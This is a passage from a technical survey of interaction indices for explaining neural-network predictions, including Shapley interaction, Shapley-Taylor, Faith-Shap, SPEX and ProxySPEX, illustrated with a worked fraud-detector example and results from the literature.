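According to Fujimoto and colleagues, Owen defined an interaction index for pairs, which Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered twenty years later. *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Grabisch and Roubens, 1999) supplied axioms for a version that covers groups of any size. Grabisch and Roubens start from the value two players would have if they were merged into one. If "large" and "foreign" are merged into a single feature, the detector needs both that feature and "night", so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Without the other, "large" and "foreign" each have a value of 0. The interaction is the merged feature's value minus these two separate values, $1/2-0-0=1/2$.

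For a pair, there is an equivalent way to get this number. Take the Shapley value of "large" when "foreign" is always present, which is 1/2, and subtract its value when "foreign" is always absent, which is 0. The recursive axiom extends this comparison to larger groups: the score of a group is the score of the group without $j$ when $j$ is always present, minus the same score when $j$ is always absent. Once the single-feature scores are fixed, all the others follow. If the single-feature scores are Shapley values, the result is the Shapley interaction index:

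$$I(S)=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(C)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{a(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}$$

For the fraud detector, each of the three features scores 1/3 and each of the three pairs scores 1/2, so the scores total 2.5 even though the output is 1. Going to order three adds a three-way score of 1 and leaves the other scores unchanged, which raises the total to 3.5.

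The Banzhaf interaction index uses the same recursion but a different starting point. The Banzhaf value averages a feature's effect over all groups of the other features with equal weight, where the Shapley value averages over orderings. For groups this becomes

$$B(S)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-|S|}}\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus S}\Delta_S v(C)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{a(T)}{2^{\,|T|-|S|}}$$

The Banzhaf interaction index satisfies 2-efficiency instead of efficiency. 2-efficiency requires that two merged features score the sum of their separate scores. The detector gets 1/4 for each feature and 1/2 for each pair. Merging "large" and "foreign" gives a feature that scores 1/2, as the axiom requires. This property is attractive when the division into features is somewhat arbitrary, as with a word that a language model reads as two tokens. However, even the single-feature scores need not add up to the prediction.

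In the usual interpretation, given in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025), a positive Shapley interaction score for a pair of features means that they complement each other, a negative score means that they are redundant, and a score of zero means that there is no interaction on average. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that members of a larger group may still interact when the group's score is zero, because a zero rules out only a simultaneous effect of the whole group, and only on average.

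The recursive axiom is the weak point in this derivation. Tsai and colleagues consider it less natural than Shapley's axioms, and even Fujimoto and colleagues, who defend the index, call it "tailor-made". Fujimoto and colleagues replace it with a condition on groups whose members have no effect until all of them are present. Such a group should get the same score as a single feature that replaces it. "Large" and "foreign" form such a group, so their score has to be 1/2. Given linearity, symmetry and a version of the dummy axiom for such groups, this condition is equivalent to the recursive axiom, so the index doesn't depend on a technical device.

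The result still depends on which condition is chosen. Fujimoto and colleagues also consider a condition under which such a group's score is any one member's score times a fixed multiple that depends only on the group's size. This condition leads to the chaining index, which gives each pair in the detector a score of 2/3. The single-feature scores are Shapley values under both conditions.

Gevaert and Saeys explain why the total of 2.5 doesn't trouble game theorists. The Shapley values already divide the whole output among the players, and the pair scores only add information about which players work well together, so it would make no sense to give the pairs a share as well. In machine learning, they argue, the effects of single features and of groups are separate parts of one function, so it is reasonable to want them to add up.

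### Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap

The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues keeps efficiency and drops the recursive axiom. Its extra requirement is the interaction distribution axiom, which covers functions like $u_T$ that consist of one pure interaction. A group strictly inside $T$ must score zero unless its size equals the order of the explanation. For order $k$, the scores are

$$I^{(k)}(S)=\begin{cases}a(S) & \text{if } |S|<k\\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{k\,\Delta_S v(C)}{n\,\binom{n-1}{|C|}}=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{a(T)}{\binom{|T|}{k}} & \text{if } |S|=k\end{cases}$$

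The Shapley-Taylor index keeps the Möbius coefficients of groups below the top order and distributes the coefficients of groups larger than the top order among the top-order terms. The name comes from the Taylor series, which describes a function near a point with a few low-order terms and collects the rest in a remainder.

The scores can also be computed from random orderings of the features. A pair's score is the average of its discrete derivative, measured in each ordering with only the features that come before both members present. For "large" and "foreign", the derivative is 1 if "night" comes first and 0 otherwise. "Night" comes first in a third of all orderings, so the pair scores 1/3. Each individual feature scores 0 because none has any effect on its own.

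Tsai and colleagues take another route to a unique answer. They treat an explanation as a set of predictions, in which the scores of all the groups inside $S$ should add up to approximately $v(S)$. Faith-Shap chooses the scores that minimise the squared error

$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{T\subseteq S,\;|T|\le k}F(T)\Bigr)^{2},\qquad \mu(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

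while matching the empty and complete masks exactly. At order one, the same weights give ordinary Shapley values. Among indices that are best fits of this kind, Faith-Shap is the only one that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. In terms of Möbius coefficients, it is

$$F(S)=a(S)+(-1)^{k-|S|}\,\frac{|S|}{k+|S|}\binom{k}{|S|}\sum_{T\supset S,\;|T|>k}\frac{\binom{|T|-1}{k}}{\binom{|T|+k-1}{k+|S|}}\,a(T)$$

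The formula is unwieldy, but for the fraud detector we can solve the fit directly. Efficiency gives $p=1/3-s$. The explanation therefore predicts $s$ with one feature present and $2s+p=s+1/3$ with two. The detector returns 0 in both cases, and with three features the weights are equal, so the fit minimises $s^2+(s+1/3)^2$. This gives $s=-1/6$ and $p=1/2$.

The predictions of the order-two scores can be compared with what the detector does:

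| Features kept | Detector | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| any one | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/6 |
| any two | 0 | 7/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| all three | 1 | 5/2 | 1 | 1 |

Shapley-Taylor matches the detector's output on five of the eight masks and is off by 1/3 on the other three. Faith-Shap matches on only two, but its errors are smaller, and its total squared error is half as large. At order three, both indices give a three-way term of 1 and zeros elsewhere, which matches the detector exactly.

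Another version, Faith-Banzhaf, gives every mask the same weight and satisfies 2-efficiency instead of efficiency. It is off by 1/8 on each of the detector's eight outputs.

In the table below, the three shared axioms are linearity, symmetry and dummy. Efficiency refers to the version extended to groups, which counts all scores up to the chosen order.

| Index | Three shared axioms | Efficiency | Recursive | 2-efficiency | Interaction distribution | Best fit |
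|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | yes | only at order $n$ | yes | no | yes | only at order $n$ |
| Shapley interaction | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Banzhaf interaction | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Shapley-Taylor | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Faith-Shap | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |

### The case against each index

Dhamdhere and colleagues blame the missing efficiency axiom for two faults in the Shapley interaction index, exaggerated effects and wrong signs. For a product of $n$ features with an output of 1, the pair scores add up to $n/2$, so the exaggeration grows with the size of the interaction and no fixed correction will remove it. Their example of a wrong sign is

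$$x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3$$

with all features equal to 1. They expect each feature to score 1 and the pairs to share $c$, and Shapley-Taylor gives exactly that. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair $c/2$. If someone tries to restore efficiency by subtracting half of each pair score from the Shapley values of its two features, each feature is left with $1-c/6$. (The paper prints $1-c/3$, but its own definition gives $1-c/6$.) With $c=12$ that is −1, although each feature on its own raises the output by 1.

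The exaggeration is real if people read the scores as parts of a whole. The argument about signs is weaker, because Faith-Shap, which satisfies efficiency, also gives each feature $1-c/6$ here. The negative score is wrong as a statement about a feature on its own, but it makes sense as a coefficient in a best fit, because the pair scores overshoot when two features are present and the single scores compensate.

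Their other main example is a majority vote. With three features, it returns 1 when at least two are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero, which Dhamdhere and colleagues find unexpected in a function that depends on features acting together. The zero is an average of two opposite effects. When the third feature is absent, the pair's discrete derivative is $1-0-0+0=1$, because both are needed. When it is present, the discrete derivative is $1-1-1+0=-1$, because either is enough. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3, which seems more sensible. But Faith-Shap, which is also efficient, gives each pair zero, so efficiency doesn't explain the difference. Dhamdhere and colleagues also object that the Shapley interaction index gives the group of three a score of −2, but Shapley-Taylor gives the same score at order three, since −2 is the Möbius coefficient. Their objection is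 stronger for larger votes, where the sum of the Shapley interaction scores of all groups keeps growing and switching sign while the output stays at 1.

Tsai and colleagues object to Shapley-Taylor because it favours top-order interactions. At order two, a feature's own score is simply $v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)$, its effect when all other features are missing. In their team task, nobody can produce anything alone, so each person scores 0. If the penalty per pair is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the whole team produces nothing, and by efficiency and symmetry the pairs must score 0 too. Every score is then 0, although teams of five or six produce 3 units. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the contribution of 1 and penalty of 0.2 used to build the example.

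With the original penalty of 0.1, the indices disagree even about the sign of the pair score. The discrete derivative for two people is 1.9 when nobody else is on the team, −1.1 when one other person is, and −0.1 in every larger team. What each index reports depends on how much weight it gives to those small teams:

| Index, 11 people | Weight with nobody else | Weight with one other person | Pair score |
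|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 1 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order two | 0.182 | 0.164 | 0.10 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 0.045 | 0.082 | −0.09 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.002 | 0.018 | −0.11 |

Tsai and colleagues regard a negative score as correct because cooperation has diminishing returns in nearly all teams. This is reasonable, but the 1.9 is more useful to someone who wants to know whether two people are enough to start the task. The example also suits a best-fit method because the value function is exactly quadratic except for teams of one.

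A better reason to worry about small contexts in deep networks is that they are likely to be off-distribution. A Shapley-Taylor score for one word in a twenty-word review, for example, comes from inputs with at least nineteen words missing. At the opposite extreme, the index that Fujimoto and colleagues call external measures a group's discrete derivative with all other features present, which keeps it as close as possible to the real input. But it gives every feature and every pair in the fraud detector a score of 1, for a total of 6, so it has a severe form of the exaggeration problem.

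Interactions can also be reported separately for each context size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, define a pair's interaction as the change in one feature's Shapley value when the other is present instead of absent, which is the Shapley interaction index. They show that this index gives every context size equal weight, and they report the average for each size separately. This helps when an interaction depends on context size. For example, two eyes in a photograph may interact only when enough of the face is visible. In the majority vote, the separate averages would be +1 and −1, while the index is zero.

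Examples from real text don't settle the dispute, because they can establish only that a result is plausible. Dhamdhere and colleagues used Shapley-Taylor and found a strong interaction in "won't be disappointed", which they read as negation. Tsai and colleagues used Faith-Shap and found that "never" and "forgot" each counted against a film but together counted strongly in its favour. Both results are plausible.

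### Attempts to unify the indices

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, introduced $n$-Shapley values, where $n$ stands for the order and not for the number of features. They form a sequence from ordinary Shapley values at order one to a complete decomposition of the prediction when the order equals the number of features. That decomposition links the scores to generalized additive models. The top-order scores are the same as in the Shapley interaction index, and a correction to the lower orders restores efficiency. At order two, the correction is the subtraction that Dhamdhere and colleagues tried:

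$$\phi_i-\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i} I(\{i,j\})$$

Higher orders need a recursion that uses Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence of fractions, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains.

For the fraud detector, $n$-Shapley values coincide with Faith-Shap. The two differ if the detector has a fourth condition, for instance that the recipient is new:

| Index, order two | Three conditions: feature, pair | Total | Four conditions: feature, pair | Total |
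|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3, 1/2 | 2.5 | 1/4, 1/3 | 3 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4, 1/2 | 2.25 | 1/8, 1/4 | 2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0, 1/3 | 1 | 0, 1/6 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6, 1/2 | 1 | −1/5, 3/10 | 1 |
| $n$-Shapley values | −1/6, 1/2 | 1 | −1/4, 1/3 | 1 |

For all three efficient indices, a feature's own score plus half of each of its pair scores always equals its ordinary Shapley value. With three conditions, Shapley-Taylor gives $0+\tfrac12(\tfrac13+\tfrac13)=\tfrac13$ and Faith-Shap gives $-\tfrac16+\tfrac12(\tfrac12+\tfrac12)=\tfrac13$. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) prove the equality for order-two Shapley interactions in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. The indices therefore give each feature the same total but divide it differently between the feature's own score and its pair scores.

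Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, generalise the idea of dividing up pure interactions to functions of continuous inputs. They show that, under modest assumptions, such a function also has a unique and complete breakdown of its interactions into parts they call synergies. Methods differ in how they distribute the synergies. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn conclude that researchers need to identify their goals and contexts when choosing a method, which seems right given how many defensible answers the fraud detector has.

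Gevaert and Saeys describe feature removal and the index in a single framework. A removal rule splits the model into a sum of functions, one for each group of features, and the index combines these functions using fixed coefficients. Gevaert and Saeys show that this framework covers any attribution method that works by removing features, including methods designed without game theory in mind. They caution that methods satisfying the same axioms can still contradict each other in practice.

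Baniecki and colleagues ask whether an interaction can have a direction. Their meta-attribution keeps feature $i$ present and measures how much feature $j$ changes the attribution of $i$. Applied to Shapley values, it splits each Shapley-Taylor pair score into two directed parts that are always equal, so the direction adds no information. The direction becomes informative with methods that use more than masked outputs, such as integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a feature along a straight line from the baseline to the input. For $x_1+x_1x_2^2$ with a zero baseline, the directed version assigns one third of the interaction to the influence of $x_2$ on the attribution of $x_1$, and two thirds to the influence of $x_1$ on the attribution of $x_2$. The two shares differ because $x_2$ is squared, which masked outputs alone could not reveal.

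An analyst can at least check whether the order is high enough by raising it and seeing whether the scores change. When the order rises from two to three, the fraud detector's pair scores fall to zero, from 1/3 in Shapley-Taylor and from 1/2 in Faith-Shap. A drop like that is a sign that the pair scores contained larger interactions. This check doesn't work for the Shapley interaction index, because its scores don't depend on the order. For the other two indices, the computation required limits how high an order the analyst can check.

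### What the axioms guarantee

The axioms guarantee that two analysts who use the same value function, index and order get the same scores, and that a feature gets zero if it never changes the value function. They do not guarantee that the value function is a good one. In the earlier example with two features that were always equal, all five indices would have given the pair the same score, because there was no higher-order term to distribute. That score was still 0, −1/2 or −5, depending on the removal rule and on how the model behaved at an input that never occurs.

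Nor do the axioms get around the earlier problem that networks with different internal steps can have the same outputs. Code each feature of the payment as 1 if present and 0 if not. One network could detect fraud with a single unit:

$$\max(0,\;x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$$

Another could use two units, the first of which responds only to "large" and "foreign" together:

$$\max\bigl(0,\;\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)+x_3-1\bigr)$$

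The single-unit and two-unit networks both return 1 when all three features are present and 0 for every other mask, so every index gives them identical scores at every order. The single-unit network never combines features two at a time, and the two-unit network does so for only one pair, but Faith-Shap gives every pair 1/2 in both networks. Someone who saw only these scores might wrongly suppose that the single-unit network combines features in pairs. For the two-unit network, only an inspection of the network itself would show which pair has its own unit.

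## Computing interactions on a full-size network

Most interaction indices average over contexts, so an exact score requires the network's output for every mask. Sixteen features have 65,536 masks, which is manageable, but 100 features have about $1.3\times10^{30}$. Limiting the interaction order doesn't solve the problem, because 100 features still form 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. Practical methods avoid most of this computation by making assumptions about the network or accepting sampling error.

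### Gradients instead of masks

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, do without masks. Their method, Integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients twice. The integrated-gradients score of feature $i$, which follows a straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$, is itself a function of the input, so the same procedure can measure how much feature $j$ contributes to it. For two different features the result is

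$$\Gamma_{ij}(x)=(x_i-b_i)(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(b+st(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,ds\,dt$$

The second derivative measures how the effect of $i$ changes as $j$ changes, so it is the continuous counterpart of the discrete derivative. The Hessian is the matrix of all these second derivatives. The scores for all pairs, including each feature paired with itself, add up to the prediction minus the baseline output.

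Many networks consist of ReLU units, which compute $\max(0,z)$. The output of such a network is like a sheet of folded paper, made of flat pieces that meet at creases. The second derivative is zero on every flat piece and undefined at the creases, so the formula returns zero however strongly the features interact. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU, after training, with the SoftPlus function

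$$\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\bigl(1+e^{\beta z}\bigr)$$

which rounds off the crease. A larger $\beta$ follows the original more closely. (The paper prints the exponent with a minus sign, which gives the mirror image.)

The unit $\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$ shows the effect of smoothing. With a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$, the output is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Without smoothing, the interaction score is 0. With smoothing, as $\beta$ grows, $\Gamma_{12}$ and $\Gamma_{21}$ each approach 0.17, and each feature's own score approaches 0.33. Because the scores converge, the exact choice of $\beta$ matters little once it is large. But the limits differ from the Möbius coefficients, which give the whole output to the pair and nothing to either feature alone. Integrated Hessians increases both features together along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Once $x_1+x_2$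 exceeds 1, increasing either feature alone raises the output, and the method counts this as that feature's own effect. Its scores are therefore not estimates of a mask-based index.

The method is fast because standard software can compute Hessians in parallel. Janizek and colleagues explained 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network with 500 features, and estimated that a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would have needed 1,000 hours. They also compared two models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a compact language model, classified it as positive and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network classified it as negative, and most of its interactions were negative.

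Integrated Hessians requires access to the network's gradients, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have, and it only measures interactions between pairs of features. *H-Sets* (2026) uses Hessians to look for larger sets of interacting features in image classifiers.

### Detecting interactions before scoring them

Another way to save work is to find out which features interact and then score only those groups. Features can only interact where their signals meet in a nonlinear unit. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) introduces Neural Interaction Detection, which traces these meeting points through the weight matrices instead of searching every possible group. *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the premise that interacting features must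 connect strongly to common hidden units, but it measures the connections with tools from topology.

Janizek and colleagues object that Neural Interaction Detection works only for plain feed-forward networks, which rules out modern language models, and that it can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. The first is a serious limitation, but whether the second matters depends on what the explanation is for. The one-unit and two-unit fraud detectors described earlier compute the same outputs in different ways. A method that uses the weights could in principle distinguish them, which no mask-based index can do.

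Archipelago, from Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, needs only the model's outputs. Its detector measures each pair's discrete derivative in two contexts, with all other features present and with all others removed, and averages the squares:

$$\bar\omega_{ij}=\frac{1}{2h_i^2h_j^2}\Bigl[\bigl(\Delta_{ij}v(N\setminus\{i,j\})\bigr)^2+\bigl(\Delta_{ij}v(\varnothing)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

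Here $h_i$ is the distance between feature $i$ and its baseline value. Testing every pair among 100 features takes about 10,000 runs of the model. Archipelago then merges interacting pairs that share a feature, so if "not" interacts with "very" and "very" with "good", all three words form one group.

Squaring prevents opposite effects from cancelling. Archipelago's detector therefore finds all three pairs in the three-feature majority vote, where the Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero. But it misses interactions that appear only when some but not all of the other features are present. Suppose a network outputs 1 (negative) if a review contains at least three of five harsh words, and 0 otherwise. For any pair of these words, the output is always 1 when the other three are present and always 0 when they are removed. Both discrete derivatives are then zero for every pair, so the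 detector reports no interactions.

Tsang and colleagues assume that such cases do not occur, arguing that real words are unlikely to interact with meaningless blanks. Their example is a review containing "bad terrible awful horrible movie". That seems a risky choice, because several words with the same meaning are just the kind of case where a network might respond to how many there are.

After forming the groups, Archipelago scores each one by its output alone, $v(S)-v(\varnothing)$, which measures the group's total contribution, not its interaction. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a score by 1, and together they lower it by 1.5. Archipelago gives the pair −1.5, while the discrete derivative is +0.5 because the words partly duplicate each other. Tsang and colleagues consider the negative number easier to interpret, and Janizek and colleagues reply that it measures something other than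 interaction. Both are right, so a reader has to know which of the two numbers is being reported. Archipelago's scores add up to the prediction only if detection has succeeded. In the example of the five harsh words, each word forms its own group and scores 0, although the output is 1.

Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, also divide the features into separate groups, but look for the division that best reproduces the prediction as a sum. Their method, iSHAP, minimises

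$$\Bigl(f(x)-\sum_{S\in\Pi}v(S)\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{S\in\Pi}\frac{|S|(|S|-1)}{2}$$

over all divisions $\Pi$, with $v(\varnothing)$ set to zero. The second term penalises large groups, because otherwise a single group of all features would always win. Ten features already allow 115,975 divisions, so iSHAP first narrows the search. It samples contexts for each pair and uses a t-test to check whether the average interaction differs from zero. Only features linked by a chain of significant pairs may share a group. A greedy version then starts from single features and repeatedly makes the merger that improves the objective most. Finally, each group gets a Shapley value, with the groups as players.

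For one prediction of bicycle rentals from ten features, the complete $n$-Shapley decomposition had 751 non-zero terms. iSHAP's explanation was far easier to read, with two interacting groups: a day that was warm and dry for winter, and a Saturday with little wind. However, iSHAP's test can miss an interaction whose effects average to zero, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. It misses the interaction in the three-feature majority vote, where effects of +1 and −1 cancel, and the one in the five-word example for the same reason. Xu and colleagues still found that the test kept most true interactions and removed many spurious ones.

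### Sampling masks

Sampling masks at random requires no assumptions about the network's structure, but it introduces some error. In *SHAP-IQ* (2023), each sampled output updates the estimates of all interactions at once. For each group of features, the algorithm multiplies the output by a weight that depends on the mask's size and how many of the group's features the mask keeps, then adds the result to a running average. It evaluates all of the smallest and largest masks where the budget allows, and samples the rest. It also estimates the variance of each score, so an analyst can tell whether a score is distinguishable from zero. The variance estimate covers only sampling error, not the effect of the choice of removal rule.

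*shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) is a software library that includes SHAP-IQ, other estimators and 100 benchmark problems. For problems with up to 16 features, Muschalik and colleagues ran every mask to get exact scores, which they compared with the estimates. No estimator was best on every problem. Regression-based estimators did best at explaining individual predictions, but lost accuracy when large interactions dominated.

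They also measured how well the exact scores of different orders reproduce the model's outputs. The usual measure is $R^2$. If $\hat v(S)$ is the output that an explanation predicts for a mask and $\bar v$ is the average output, then

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_S\bigl(v(S)-\hat v(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S\bigl(v(S)-\bar v\bigr)^2}$$

A perfect explanation scores 1. One that does no better than always predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below zero.

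The three-condition fraud detector shows how badly an explanation can predict a model's output on masked inputs. Its Shapley values of 1/3 predict an output of 1/3 when one condition is present and 2/3 when two are, but the detector returns 0 in both cases. Over the eight masks, $R^2$ is −0.90. Shapley values must sum to the full output of 1, so with only single-feature terms they overpredict when only one or two conditions are present. A linear fit without this constraint reaches an $R^2$ of 0.43, and Faith-Shap at order two reaches 0.81.

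Muschalik and colleagues used a weighted $R^2$ that emphasises nearly empty and nearly complete masks. It generally rose with the order of the explanation, with a large improvement from single features to pairs. In synthetic problems with one interaction, $R^2$ fell as that interaction included more features. Only Faith-Shap, which optimises this measure, is guaranteed to improve with every order. A pairwise explanation is therefore a reasonable first choice for a model dominated by small interactions, but may be poor for one whose output depends on five conditions holding at once.

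Sampling reduces the number of masks, but these methods still estimate a score for every group of features up to the chosen order. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of these methods at about 20 features.

### Searching for a few large interactions

SPEX extends interaction scores to inputs with around 1,000 features by assuming sparsity, meaning that only a few interactions have a large effect. It looks for Fourier coefficients instead of Möbius coefficients:

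$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,F(T)$$

The term for a group $T$ is added if the mask keeps an even number of $T$'s features and subtracted if it keeps an odd number. Each Fourier coefficient averages all the masked outputs, so noise tends to cancel. A Möbius coefficient for ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, which makes independent noise 32 times as large. Kang and colleagues report that this noise made an earlier algorithm based on Möbius coefficients fail in practice. Simple formulas convert the Fourier coefficients into Shapley values and the interaction indices described earlier.

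In its standard setting, SPEX picks 256 masks with a regular structure and runs the model on them. The Fourier transform of these outputs gives 256 sums, each of which mixes many coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them. To find which group of features a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX flips a chosen set of features in all 256 masks, removing those that were kept and restoring those that were removed, and runs the model again. A coefficient changes sign if the flipped set contains an odd number of its group's features. After about 40 different flips, the pattern of signs identifies the group. The smaller coefficients make some of the signs wrong, and an error-correcting code of the type used in telecommunications corrects them. SPEX then subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches what remains.

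With three such sets of masks, an input of 93 to 215 features takes 31,488 runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower figure of about 20,000 for 100 features. Both numbers are far smaller than $2^{100}$, but that many runs of a large language model still take a lot of compute.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. The first was sentiment analysis of film reviews with DistilBERT. The other two were HotpotQA, which has questions whose answers draw on several sentences, and DROP, which has questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. Both used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table gives $R^2$ over 10,000 random masks per input. The linear column shows the better result from Banzhaf values and LIME, a method that fits a linear model to masked outputs.

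| Task and input length | SPEX | Better linear attribution | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Sentiment, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |

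SPEX scores higher than linear attributions in every row, but by only 0.04 on the longer DROP paragraphs. Much of the gain seems to come from pairs. For inputs of 32 to 63 features, where Kang and colleagues could still compute every pair, order-two Faith-Banzhaf scored 0.90 on sentiment and 0.59 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.93 and 0.57 for SPEX. SPEX is most useful for inputs with too many pairs to compute, but its explanations of these inputs are incomplete. On the longest reviews, it found about 82 coefficients on average, which account for 71% of the variation. The rest may come from many small interactions or from large ones that the search missed.

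Kang and colleagues attribute SHAP's negative $R^2$ to the fact that Shapley values have to sum to the model's output but don't have to fit its output under other masks, much as in the fraud detector example. Estimation error probably contributes too. Their order-three Shapley-Taylor scores had an $R^2$ of 0.81 on the shortest reviews and −710.85 on reviews of 16 to 31 words. A drop that large looks more like a failed estimate than a property of the index.

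### What R-squared over random masks measures

A random mask removes each feature with a probability of one half. For a 200-word review, about 95% of masks keep between 86 and 114 words, and almost none keep 180 or more. The $R^2$ in the table therefore measures how well an explanation predicts the model's response to texts with about half their words missing. The original review corresponds to only one of the $2^{200}$ possible masks, so it has almost no influence on the $R^2$.

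Such damaged texts fall outside most models' training distribution. Kang and colleagues replaced missing words with an "unknown" token, and *ICE*'s results for GPT-2 suggest that next-token models like Llama may respond to such tokens erratically. A high $R^2$ is evidence that the search worked and that the surrogate fits the value function, but it is weak evidence about why the model gave its answer to the intact text.

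For 200 features, the weights of Muschalik and colleagues put nearly a third of the total weight on masks that remove at most a tenth of the input, and an equal share on masks that keep at most a tenth. *SPEX* weights masks differently, so its $R^2$ is not comparable with one from *shapiq*.

One of Kang and colleagues' case studies checks a SPEX explanation using text closer to the real input. They altered the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, and added a last sentence saying that pulling the lever may cause strain because "you haven't yet stretched". Llama was asked whether it is true that you should not pull the lever, and was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave many words in the last sentence a negative effect on the correct answer, and found a sizeable interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". This was surprising, since the sentence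 gives another reason not to pull the lever. But when Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%, which confirmed the negative effect in this one example.

### Fewer runs with a stand-in model

ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs by adding the assumption that interactions are hierarchical. If a group of three features has a large Fourier coefficient, its pairs and single features usually do too. Butler and colleagues tested this on 20 inputs from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each large coefficient, they removed one feature at a time from the group and checked whether the smaller group's coefficient was also among the largest. On average, it was in more than 80% of cases.

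ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the ones before, to predict the outputs. A tree that has split on one feature can easily split on a second below it, so the trees learn hierarchical interactions from little data. A short calculation then gives the trees' exact Fourier coefficients. If a tree splits on one feature and predicts $a$ on one side and $b$ on the other, the constant term is $(a+b)/2$ and the feature's coefficient is $(a-b)/2$ or its negative, depending on which side predicts $a$. For larger trees, this step is repeated at every split. ProxySPEX keeps the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough to preserve the fit in the sentiment and captioning tasks.

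Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on the three SPEX tasks and captioning, with inputs of 60 to 512 features. The paper's main text and appendix name different Llama models for the question-answering tasks. ProxySPEX fitted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a linear method that sets small coefficients to zero. It matched SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. The speedup was smaller, roughly threefold for sentiment and fivefold for captioning, because fitting the trees also takes time. With few runs, SPEX often did worse than LASSO.

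The trees did poorly on a synthetic function made of ten five-feature interactions, with no smaller interactions among the same features. A poor fit to held-out masks is a warning that the scores describe the trees rather than the network.

The hierarchy that Butler and colleagues found comes partly from using Fourier coefficients. The fraud detector has a single Möbius coefficient, for all three conditions together. Its Fourier version has eight coefficients of equal size, one for every group of conditions including the empty one, so it counts as perfectly hierarchical even though no single condition or pair has any effect alone. Conversely, a function that returns 1 when an odd number of three features is present has two non-zero Fourier coefficients but seven non-zero Möbius coefficients. Whether a network is sparse or hierarchical therefore depends on which kind of coefficient the analyst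 counts.

### Do networks use only a few interactions?

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes a stronger claim than SPEX requires. In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) claim that well-trained networks encode a small set of AND-type interactions, which reproduce the network's output for every masking of the input. An AND-type interaction takes effect only when all its features are present. In their illustration, three regions of a photograph raise the score for "dog" only if all three are visible. The size of the effect is the Möbius coefficient of that group of features.

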